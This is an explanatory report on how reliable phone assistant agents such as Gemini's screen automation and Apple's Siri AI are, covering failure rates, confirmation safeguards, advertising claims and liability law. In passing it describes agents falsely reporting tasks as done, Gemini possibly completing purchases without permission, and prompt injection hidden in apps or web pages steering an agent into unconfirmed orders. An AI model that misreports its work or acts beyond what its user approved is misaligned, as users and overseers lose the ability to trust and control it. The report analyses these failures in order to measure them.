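Overall, fewer than one in 20 "done" messages are false, so a user who mostly makes common requests will reasonably stop checking them. For rare requests, about two in five are false. Testers should therefore report the share of false "done" messages separately for rare requests.

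Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were overconfident on τ-bench, which suggests that silent failures are a real risk, since an agent that is sure of a wrong result is less likely to report a problem. But the agents gave their confidence ratings when asked after the task, which is different from what an assistant reports unprompted, so the study doesn't give a rate of silent failures. A company can't get that rate from its ordinary logs either if they record only the agent's own report. For the 1,000 requests above, such logs would show 30 failures instead of 77, and a tail failure rate of 15% instead of 50%.

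## Deciding what the assistant may do without asking

A device agent that fails on 8% of tasks can still be worth using if its user catches most of the mistakes before they do harm. Its maker can help by limiting the apps it may operate, having it ask when a request is unclear, and leaving payments to the user. Each limit also removes some of the help people wanted from the agent. Google has set most of these limits on Gemini's screen control, which it calls screen automation.

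### Gemini's limits since February 2026

On 25 February 2026, Google announced in *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* that Gemini could carry out multi-step tasks in selected food, grocery and ride apps on Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones. It has since added the Pixel 11 and Samsung's new folding phones. According to Siddiqui, the number of apps has grown much faster than the number of phones.

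| 2026 | Supported apps | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| March | 6, for food and rides | US and South Korea |
| July | More than 40 | US and South Korea |
| November | 114 | US, UK, India and Japan on Pixel phones; South Korea on other phones |

Shroff (2026) explained in *3 Google updates from Galaxy Unpacked 2026* that the July apps also covered shopping, restaurant reservations, travel and event tickets. But the user still completes the purchase. At the launch, 9to5Google reported that Gemini would send users to the app to tap the "buy" or "order" button. In May, when Google promised to automate many more kinds of tasks, Brooks (2026) wrote in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* that the user would still give "the final confirmation".

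Google's warnings have hardly changed either. Before the launch, Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* reported a warning in the app's code that users were responsible for what Gemini did and should "supervise it closely". The February and July announcements both have a footnote with the words "Supervise closely, interrupt when needed." On its help page, Google also advises against using the feature in emergencies or for tasks involving sensitive information.

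One safeguard may have become weaker on some phones. According to an earlier version of the help page, users could stop a task or take control of it at any time. Le Goff reports in *Pixel 10 : Gemini prépare les courses à l'écran* that under the current version, Pixel 10 owners can stop a task but can't take over its screen.

### A short list of apps

Google's servers send each phone a list of the apps that Gemini may operate. Each entry pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, a digital proof of who published it, so a fake copy of Uber doesn't qualify. Android can also stop Gemini from opening any other app during a task, according to Android Authority. Ordinary software enforces both limits, so they hold even when the model misreads a screen.

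A short list lets the company test and tune the agent on every app before users try it, but it excludes the apps that few people use. Suppose 60% of requests involve listed apps, where the agent fails 5% of the time, and 40% involve other apps, where it would fail 25% of the time. Without the list, 1,000 requests would produce 130 failures. With it, they would produce 30, but the agent would turn down 400 requests, 300 of which it would have completed. Giving up 300 successes to avoid 100 failures makes sense only if a failure harms the user more than three times as much as a success helps.

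The list also affects the measured failure rate. If the company counts only the tasks that the agent attempts, the rate in this example falls from 13% to 5%, even though the model is no better. Someone whose town has a single taxi firm with its own app does not benefit from the lower rate.

Having the assistant call functions instead of controlling the screen is another way to limit what can go wrong. In *Gemini task automation is slow, clunky, and super impressive*, a review for The Verge, Johnson (2026) calls reasoning through a screen designed for people an impractical and brittle way to order a pizza.

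Functions would also make confirmations easier to enforce. If an app has a function called placeOrder, the phone's software can require the user's approval whenever the agent calls it. When the agent works through the screen, placing an order is a tap like any other, perhaps on a button labelled "Continue", and something has to recognise what that tap will do. However, an agent limited to functions can do only what the app's developers chose to include.

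### Five days of errands

Johnson tested Gemini in March on a Pixel 10 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra. Gemini took about nine minutes to prepare a dinner order, partly because it had trouble finding a side of greens near the top of the screen, but it worked out that two half portions of chicken teriyaki would make the full portion she wanted. She rarely had to change the final order, and in five days Gemini never placed an order on its own.

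The feature failed a couple of times, usually within the first minute or two. In one case, the app needed permission to use Johnson's location. In another, its delivery address was still in Nevada, where she had last used it. She had to find the cause herself, but once she had fixed it, she could restart the task without trouble.

The Nevada address is a good example of a rare input that would not appear in a log of requests. The user's request was ordinary, but where she had last opened the app was unusual. The failure did little harm because it came early. If Gemini had filled a cart for the old address, she would have had to notice the mistake at checkout.

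She also tried a request similar to the flight example at the start of this report, putting the details of a real flight in her calendar and asking for an Uber that would get her to the airport in time. After a little extra guidance, Gemini found the 1:45 p.m. flight, suggested leaving at 11:30 or 11:45, and asked which she preferred. It then set up the ride in about three minutes without further help, even though she had asked to "schedule" it and Uber's app uses the word "reserve".

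### Asking when unsure

A question is useful if its answer changes what the agent should do. Briefly's *Gemini's task automation is here and it's wild* quotes another Verge test, in which Gemini asked which airport the writer meant. It then skipped the optional choice of airline, which made no difference because the airport had only one terminal.

Users can prevent some questions by giving more detail at the start. Samsung's *Gemini multi-app function not working properly on Galaxy S26* advises people to include the type of app, the store and the item if a food order or shopping request fails. This probably helps, but the user then has to do some of the interpreting.

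An agent can also decide when to ask through selective action, in which it works alone when its confidence is above some threshold and asks the user otherwise. Suppose it would fail 80 of 1,000 tasks if it never asked. Its confidence is below the threshold on 48 of those 80 tasks and on 138 of the 920 it would have completed correctly, so it asks 186 times. It does the other 814 tasks alone and fails 32 of them, or 3.9%.

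About three in four of the agent's questions are unnecessary, but its failure rate on tasks it does without asking falls from 8% to less than 4%. The improvement depends on how well the agent distinguishes tasks it would fail from tasks it would get right. The table shows results for different levels of this ability, with the number of questions fixed at 186.

| Discrimination | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Failures among the 814 tasks done alone |
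|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 48 | 138 | 32 (3.9%) |
| 60% | 30 | 156 | 50 (6.1%) |
| 50% (chance) | 15 | 171 | 65 (8.0%) |

In the last row, the agent interrupts its user just as often, but the tasks it does alone are no more reliable than before. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because the agent would still be choosing at random which tasks to do alone. This is a realistic concern, since Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence ratings on τ-bench were no better than chance at identifying which results to trust.

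The 3.9% also leaves out the tasks on which the agent asked. If the user's answers fix 40 of the 48 flagged failures, the other 8 bring the total to 40 failures in 1,000 tasks, or 4.0%. The answers can fix a task only if the agent asks about the right thing. If it asks which Sam should get the address when the problem is that there are two events on Saturday, the user can answer correctly and the message can still be wrong.

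The threshold should depend on how much harm a failure would do. If an answer would prevent the failure, asking is worthwhile when

chance of failure × cost of failure > cost of asking

Suppose the user takes ten seconds to answer a question from the agent. If a wrong coffee order would waste two minutes of the user's time, the agent should ask when its chance of failing is above 10/120, or about 8%. If a wrong pickup time could leave the user waiting at an airport for five hours, it should ask when the chance is above 10/18,000, or about 0.06%. Few agents could justify that much confidence, so for such tasks the simplest policy is to ask every time. The agent must also be well calibrated, because an overconfident agent will ask too rarely.

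### Confirming the last step

Google's rules for payments and other sensitive steps are close to that policy. According to the help page, Gemini may hand control to the user to enter a password or payment details, sign in, create an account or finalise a transaction. Gemini also "aims to ask" before messaging someone, such as a driver, or changing a delivery address.

The cautious wording suggests that, unlike the list of permitted apps, at least some of these stops depend on the model recognising the situation. If so, an unfamiliar checkout page could cause the model both to tap the wrong thing and to skip the confirmation. Google promises on its sales page, *Task Assistance with Gemini*, that Gemini never spends money until the user has reviewed the details and confirmed. Yet the help page lists completing a purchase without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes. It also warns that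 prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an app, email or web page to trick the agent, could lead to an unconfirmed order.

Johnson never saw an unauthorised purchase, but she doesn't say how many tasks she ran. Even if she ran 50, the true rate could be as high as about 6% by the rule of three. Testing the sales page's claim of "never" would take far more tasks, including many with unfamiliar checkout pages.

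Even if the confirmation always appears, it prevents only the errors that the user notices. Google's announcements and help page don't give a figure for how many errors users notice. The press tests show that attentive people can catch some. Le Goff reports that when Singh asked for a coffee from an old order, Gemini added everything else in that order too. Other attempts needed corrections to the products or got stuck on a control for choosing the time. But reviewers check results more carefully than most people, and they can't report the errors they missed.

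It is still unclear whether ordinary users read the checkout page or approve it by habit. The answer could matter as much as the quality of the model. Suppose an agent prepares 5% of orders wrongly, and its users, who have learned to be careful, catch 80% of the errors. Then 1% of the orders placed are wrong. A new version prepares only 1% wrongly, but its users trust it and catch only 20% of the errors, so 0.8% of the orders placed are wrong, nearly as many as before, even though the model makes a fifth as many errors.

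People have good reason to pay less attention. Someone who orders groceries weekly from an agent that gets one order in 200 wrong will see an error about once every four years. Some errors also can't be spotted at checkout. For example, the page for booking a ride shows the pickup time and the price, but not the airline's email about the changed departure.

A company could measure whether people check orders before confirming them by giving them test accounts, changing one item in some of the prepared orders, and counting how many people notice. If 200 people each got one changed order and 130 noticed, the share of people in general who would notice is probably between 58% and 71%. The company should repeat the test after the participants have confirmed several dozen correct orders, because the habit of confirming without checking takes time to form.

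### Undo and handing back control

If an action is easy to reverse, the agent can do it without asking and let the user correct it afterwards. For example, the agent can add an item to a shopping cart because the user can remove it with one tap before paying. A phone could make more actions reversible by holding the agent's messages for a minute before sending them, or by moving files to a bin for a month instead of deleting them immediately. But the user still has to notice the mistake in time, and many actions can't be undone. For instance, a restaurant may refuse to cancel an order once it has started cooking.

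Leaving an order as a draft is a safeguard, but it can also create an unusual condition for a later task. If a user asks Gemini to prepare an order and doesn't complete it, the items may remain in the cart. The next time they ask for milk and eggs, the agent may find last week's already there and have to decide whether to keep them.

Undo also helps little when nobody is watching. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, the guide to a related feature that works in a web browser, advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks. A user who is offline when the task runs may be unable to stop a mistake.

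When the agent has to hand a task back, the user needs to know what it has done and what is blocking it. Johnson found that Gemini was poor at explaining why it couldn't do something, so she had to discover the location and address problems herself. A message such as "The app is set to deliver to Nevada. Should I use your home address?" would have let her fix the problem with a quick reply.

The agent also has to resume properly after an interruption. According to Shroff, users can handle one detail themselves and then return control to Gemini. But El Día's *La era del celular autónomo* reports that, in a test of the Pixel 11, Gemini lost track of what was on the screen after brief interruptions while booking a table through OpenTable. Google replied that it was working on a fix. Gemini can also ask the user to take over a step it could normally do itself, which Google lists as a known error.

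### Whether the limits defeat the purpose

Critics argue that an assistant with this many limits doesn't save much work. T3's *Gemini creeping towards total control of your phone* questions why anyone would automate a task they have to watch when they could open an app and make a few taps. Engadget notes that app designers have spent years making tasks such as calling an Uber easy. El Día concludes that doing the tasks by hand is currently faster and more reliable, because constantly checking for errors cancels out the time saved.

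Johnson, by contrast, considers checking the order before paying "the only sane way to use this feature right now" and doesn't mind the extra step. She also doesn't much mind that Gemini is slow, because it works in the background while the user does something else, such as checking for a passport before leaving home.

The disagreement is partly about how much attention the agent needs from the user. Suppose an order takes two minutes by hand. Giving the request takes 15 seconds and checking the cart takes 20, so the agent saves 85 seconds when it succeeds. If 8% of orders go wrong and each takes five minutes to sort out, that adds an average of 24 seconds per order, and the user still saves about a minute. But a user who watches the agent for nine minutes spends more than four times as long as the order would have taken by hand.

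An assistant can still be useful if the user has to check its work at the end, but usually not if the user has to watch it the whole time. Google asks for both. It advertises the feature as running in the background, but on its help page it calls monitoring tasks "the most important way to protect against risk". Most users can reasonably ignore that advice for an order that ends at a checkout page, as long as they check the cart carefully. The advice matters more when an early step can do harm, such as changing an address in an account or sending a message.

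Critics are right that the assistant is less autonomous than the advertising suggests. If someone asks for a ride home and then has to take out the phone to confirm it, the assistant has only filled in a form. That help is still useful for a long grocery list, but much less useful for a ride that takes three taps to book.

A company could remove some confirmations without losing the protection they provide. If a user orders the same coffee every morning, ordinary software can compare the new cart with the last one and skip the confirmation only when the items, price and address are identical. The user would then see confirmations mainly when something had changed, and might read them more carefully because they appeared less often.

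## Making and judging commercial reliability claims

Most people can't test an assistant before they buy the phone it runs on, so they judge it by what its maker claims. Apple advertised a new Siri for months before it worked well enough to release, then agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit over the advertising. But the lawsuit was about whether the new features existed, not how often they failed.

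### The Siri that Apple announced in 2024

In June 2024, Apple previewed a Siri that would use personal context, understand what was on the screen and act inside apps. Apple showed a user asking about their mother's flight and lunch plans, with answers drawn from Mail and Messages. MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026) recounts that Apple then promoted these features in product presentations, on its website and in a television commercial with the actor Bella Ramsey.

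The iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024 without the new Siri features Apple had announced. In March 2025, Apple postponed the features and withdrew its advertisements for them. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman obtained details of an internal meeting at which Robby Walker, who was in charge of Siri, said the features weren't ready for the public, although competitors might have launched them in the same state or worse. *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025) quotes Gurman's report that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. At those rates, someone who made ten requests a day would see two or three failures daily. Willison called that unacceptable for a consumer product.

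This is a leaked, second-hand figure, and the quoted report doesn't give the number or kinds of requests or define "properly". It may still be the closest thing to a success rate for Siri that has become public.

Three months later, Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software, gave his own account in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025). He said that Apple had planned two versions of the underlying system. The first was working before the June 2024 announcement, and Apple was highly confident of releasing it by December, or by spring at the latest. Its engineers spent months improving the search and getting Siri to work with more app actions, but the quality stayed too low. Apple then moved to the second version, which extended the same design across all of Siri. Federighi said that Apple would not announce another date until that version met its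 standards internally.

According to both the leak and the interview, the features worked, but not often enough. A demonstration is a poor way to detect this problem because it needs only one successful attempt. An assistant that succeeds two-thirds of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Buyers saw that Siri could find the mother's flight, but they had no way to tell how often it would find their own flights.

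### A lawsuit about availability

In April 2025, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, reviewed Apple's claims and concluded that the company had falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now", CTV News reports. Such a claim is fairly easy to check, because a feature is either on the phone or not, but checking a claim that the feature works reliably takes hundreds of tests.

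iPhone buyers also sued Apple for false advertising and unfair competition. Their complaint alleged that Apple had promoted abilities that "did not exist at the time, do not exist now", and would not exist for at least two years. It also cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which the improved Siri was the feature that potential buyers most looked forward to.

The two sides reached an agreement in December 2025 and filed the terms in court in May 2026. Apple did not admit wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026), it said the claims were about the "availability of two additional features".

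The conditions for payment also concern availability. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple's $250 Million Siri Settlement*, claimants must certify that they bought the phone expecting certain Siri features and did not receive them. They don't have to show that Siri ever failed at a request, so the settlement gives no guidance on how often an assistant may fail after release.

The settlement is not yet final. A judge gave preliminary approval in July 2026, and buyers have until 21 December to submit a claim. The final hearing is on 24 February 2027, and payments will begin several months later, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). The agreement set an initial payment of $25 per phone and a maximum of $95. In November, the buyers' lawyers estimated at least $61 based on early claims, but the payment will shrink if more people claim (MacRumors, 2026). At $61 each, the $250 million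 would cover about 4.1 million phones before legal fees, or 11% of the roughly 36 million that qualify.

Apple also faces a lawsuit from shareholders, led by South Korea's National Pension Service, who blame the delays for billions in stock market losses (Fortune, 2026). Apple has asked the court to dismiss it. If the case continues, Apple may have to hand over internal records of how ready Siri was, according to The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m*. By settling with the buyers, Apple avoided a trial that could have made such records public.

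### The release

Apple released Siri AI in English in September 2026 and added five more languages in October. Apple still labels the assistant a beta, meaning unfinished software that people may use. According to Lautier's *Fiasco Siri*, European iPhones did not get it at launch.

Press reactions were mixed. Christoffel listed more than a hundred things that Siri AI could do on an iPhone, while SlashGear's writer couldn't get it to read out a bank balance. Both accounts can be right, because a list of abilities shows which requests can succeed but not how often they do.

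Siri's abilities are also changing. In November, Apple released a test version of iOS 27.3 that lets developers connect more of their apps' content and actions to Siri. Hindustan Times' *iOS 27.3 gives iPhones agentic AI powers* gives the example of a user asking Siri whether the sneakers saved in a shopping app are on sale. Siri will not shop or pay on its own. Any success rate Apple measured in September would not cover most of these new requests.

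On an earnings call that month, Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said that Siri handled more than 2.5 billion requests a day. Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026) points out that he meant all of Siri, including the old commands. The number shows how much people use Siri, but failures can raise it. If one request in five failed and people repeated each one until it worked, 2 billion tasks would generate 2.5 billion requests. At that volume, even a 1% failure rate would mean 25 million failures a day.

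### What Apple's evaluation measures

While testing iOS 27 with the public, Apple published an evaluation of the models behind the new features. For most of the results, people compared an answer from the new system with one from the old. The last column of the table shows the remaining comparisons, in which people presumably had no preference.

| New system | Preferred new | Preferred old | Remainder |
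|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, questions about images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% |

These are substantial improvements, but a preference share doesn't measure how often the assistant succeeds. Graders may prefer the clearer of two right answers or the less wrong of two wrong ones.

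Even if the graders had always preferred a right answer to a wrong one, the results would say very little about failures. The change in the failure rate is

(share where only the new answer is wrong) − (share where only the old answer is wrong)

For AFM 3 Core, the share of requests where only the new model fails can't exceed 23.3%, because graders would prefer the old answer in every such case. The share where only the old model fails can't exceed 45.6%. The new model's failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 45.6 percentage points lower than the old model's to 23.3 points higher. A lower rate is much more likely, but we can't tell from the preferences how much lower.

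Apple's graders also scored answers one at a time, which could have produced an absolute figure, but Apple published only relative gains from these scores, such as a 36% improvement in "overall response satisfaction" for AFM 3 Cloud. If that measure is the percentage of satisfactory answers, it could have risen from 50% to 68% or from 70% to about 95%. The first rise would leave 32% of answers unsatisfactory, and the second about 5%.

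Apple assigns agentic tool use to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, but it doesn't report how often the model calls the right function or completes a task in an app. For a device agent, this is the most important gap in Apple's results. Apple does report that the model improved on AFM 3 Cloud by about 10% in satisfaction with text, and by 14% in both image understanding and mathematics. Apple's own employees graded the models, and the results are for versions that the company was still changing.

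Apple promised updated evaluations in a technical report "later this summer". The equivalent report for the previous models came out on 17 July 2025 (Apple, 2025). The new one does not appear to have come out by late November 2026. A month earlier, Simon (2026) wrote in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that Apple had not published a model card (a document describing what a model is, what it is for and how well it performs) for AFM 3 Core Advanced either.

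Apple's guide for developers contains some of the company's most useful reliability information. It advises them to avoid using the on-device model for basic maths, code and logical reasoning. Simon found some support for this when he gave 20 maths problems to Apple's model and three others on a Mac, and Apple's model came last. This was a very small test, but Apple's advice is specific enough to act on. For example, a developer whose app has to work out a pickup time can do the subtraction in ordinary code.

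### What Google's wording promises

Google advises supervising Gemini closely and says that Gemini "aims to ask" before certain actions. Neither statement gives a rate that anyone could test. Because "aims to" describes Google's intention, even frequent failures to ask wouldn't prove the second statement false.

A promise that Gemini never spends money before the user confirms means a rate of unconfirmed payments of exactly zero, which no number of tests can establish. Google could support a narrower claim if ordinary software blocked every payment until the user pressed a button. It could then describe that mechanism and list the apps where it applies.

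Google's 85% score for FunctionGemma is easier to check because Google named the model and the test. But the score measures how well the model turns commands into function calls, and it doesn't show how often Gemini gets someone a taxi.

OpenAI's published scores for everyday tasks come closer to what a buyer needs. OpenAI designed the benchmark itself, but it has at least shown that a company can measure this kind of task and publish an imperfect result.

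### Two companies that advertised a number

Regulators have challenged at least two companies over specific accuracy figures for AI products. Neither product was a device agent, but both cases show what can go wrong with such a figure.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content. If half the texts in such a test come from AI, guessing is 50% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, the company had trained or tuned the model to work well only on academic writing, but marketed it for much wider use.

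An assistant whose maker tests it only on common requests has the same problem. Even if the tool had been 98% accurate on academic writing, it would have been right only 62% of the time for a customer whose texts were one-fifth academic (0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 53%).

Workado accepted an order that the FTC made final in August 2025. Under the order, the company may make claims about the tool's effectiveness only if they are true and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance.

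Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sold hospitals a generative model that summarised patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that the model has made up. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that its figures were probably inaccurate. His office did not publish a rate of its own. Pieces denied breaking the law, and the settlement did not include a fine.

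Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 summaries contains a severe hallucination takes about 300,000 summaries without one, by the rule of three. If a clinician needs five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, that is 25,000 hours of checking. If Pieces instead counted errors per statement, and each summary contained 20 statements, up to one summary in 5,000 could include a severe error. Doctors might also disagree about which errors are severe.

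The settlement addresses this ambiguity. If Pieces advertises a measurement of its model's output, it must either explain what the measurement means and how Pieces calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. A phone maker that followed the same rule would have to explain what it meant by a "task" and by "completed".

### The US duty to have evidence

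The FTC's 1984 policy statement on advertising requires companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them. This applies to a claim like "completes 95% of tasks" but not to "your most delightful assistant yet", because there is no agreed way to test the latter.

If a company advertises that tests prove something, it must have at least those tests. Otherwise, the FTC decides how much evidence the company needs by considering the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable. A company should therefore need better evidence for a claim about bank transfers than for one about playlists.

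The duty also covers claims that an advertisement only implies. If a commercial shows an assistant finding a flight in a crowded mailbox, viewers may reasonably conclude that it usually can. According to FTC guidance on online advertising, a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't cure a false one. For example, a warning to supervise an assistant closely isn't evidence that it works.

A company must have evidence for its claims, but it doesn't have to publish it. The FTC can ask to see the evidence, but buyers usually can't. A company can also avoid having to support a reliability figure by advertising features without numbers, which may be one reason makers publish so few failure rates.

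### What changes in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers the harm a product does rather than how its maker advertises it. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. The 1985 directive did not mention software, and lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. The new one expressly includes software, wherever it runs. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

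People who claim compensation don't have to prove that the maker was careless. They have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Several other changes matter for assistants:

- **Data.** The directive covers the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work. If an assistant deletes the only copy of a family's photos, they may have a claim. If they can restore the photos from a backup for free, they may have no loss to claim for.
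- **Updates.** A maker can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, if it comes from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety.
- **Evidence.** Once claimants have made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely.

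Under the evidence rule, a claimant could use a company's internal test results in court, for example if they showed that an assistant often deleted the wrong files. A company might respond by testing less, but it would then have little evidence that its product was safe.

Advertising can also affect liability, because courts consider how the maker presents the product. If a company promises that its assistant never deletes anything without asking, people can reasonably expect that level of safety. Warnings can affect what they expect too, but according to the directive's recitals, a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe.

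However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, so it excludes purely financial losses. If an assistant books a taxi for the wrong day and the user misses a flight, the user can't recover the price of the ticket under it, though contract law might help. Most of the failures described in earlier sections would also fall outside the directive, but it is more likely to matter if an assistant sets the wrong reminder for someone's heart medicine.

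### Judging a claim that an assistant "completes 95% of tasks"

These laws leave most of the checking to the buyer or reviewer, who can use the following questions. The answer to each can change what the 95% means.

1. **Which tasks?** Look for a list of the apps, languages and kinds of request. If the test covers only supported apps, and 30% of what people ask involves other apps, then the assistant completes about two-thirds of all requests (0.7 × 95%). The phones should also have realistic mailboxes and interruptions.
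2. **How did the maker weight them?** A benchmark usually counts every task equally. Ask whether the mix comes from an operational profile, whose use it describes and when someone last updated it.
3. **How many attempts did each task get?** If a task counted as done when any of three attempts succeeded, the success rate on single attempts could be as low as 63%. Ask for first-attempt results, and for pass^k if people will repeat the task.
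4. **What counted as success?** Check whether the right result was enough or whether side effects, such as an extra message, also counted as failures. Ask how the maker counted refusals, questions to the user and tasks that the user had to finish.
5. **Who confirmed it?** In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the assistant completed 92.3%, but counting its own "done" messages would have given 97%. Someone should check the final state of the app, and preferably someone who doesn't work for the maker.
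6. **What is the tail failure rate?** If one request in ten is rare, an overall success rate of 95% allows the assistant to fail on half of the rare ones. Ask separately about payments, deletions and messages, where a failure does the most harm.
7. **How wide is the interval?** If the assistant completed 19 of 20 tasks, its true rate could be anywhere from 76% to 99%. If it completed 950 of 1,000, the range is 93.5% to 96.2%.
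8. **Which version was it?** Ask for the version of the assistant and the operating system, the model of phone and the date. If a server chooses the model, the maker may be able to replace it without any visible update on the phone.

Makers will often leave some of these questions unanswered. Someone judging the claim can assume the worst plausible answer to each and see whether their decision changes. A claimed 95% that might really be 63% is good enough for an assistant that suggests songs, since the user can just skip one, but not for an assistant that sends messages on its own.

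A claim may also be too vague to fix this way. "Up to 95% accurate" is true even if the assistant reached 95% on only one kind of task. "Fails half as often" could mean that the failure rate fell from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%.

### Rewriting the claim

Suppose that a maker wants to advertise that its assistant "completes 95% of tasks", and that it has tested 800 common tasks and 400 rare ones, with one attempt at each. The assistant completed 776 of the common tasks (97%) and 300 of the rare ones (75%). In real use, 90% of requests are common, so the weighted success rate is

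0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 75% = 94.8%

The original claim is therefore correct after rounding, but it leaves out nearly everything that a buyer needs to judge it. A supported version could read as follows:

> In November 2026, outside testers gave version 4.2 of the assistant 1,200 different English-language tasks in the 60 apps it supports. They used phones that held volunteers' own messages and calendars, allowed one attempt per task and checked each result in the app. The assistant completed 97% of common tasks and 75% of unusual ones. About one everyday request in ten is unusual, so its success rate in everyday use would be 94.8% (95% confidence interval: 93.7% to 95.9%). In about 2% of everyday requests, it would fail but report success.

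The last figure uses invented counts of 10 silent failures among the common tasks and 40 among the rare ones. Weighting them the same way gives 0.9 × 10/800 + 0.1 × 40/400, or 2.1%.

The full claim is too long for a billboard, but the maker could put it on its website and advertise that the assistant "completed 97% of common requests and 75% of unusual ones in independent tests of supported apps". Buyers could then estimate the success rate for their own mix of requests. If 30% of a buyer's requests are unusual, the expected success rate is 90.4%.

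The maker also has to keep the claim up to date. If an update changes how the assistant reads the screen, the maker should repeat the test before using the old figures to sell the new version.
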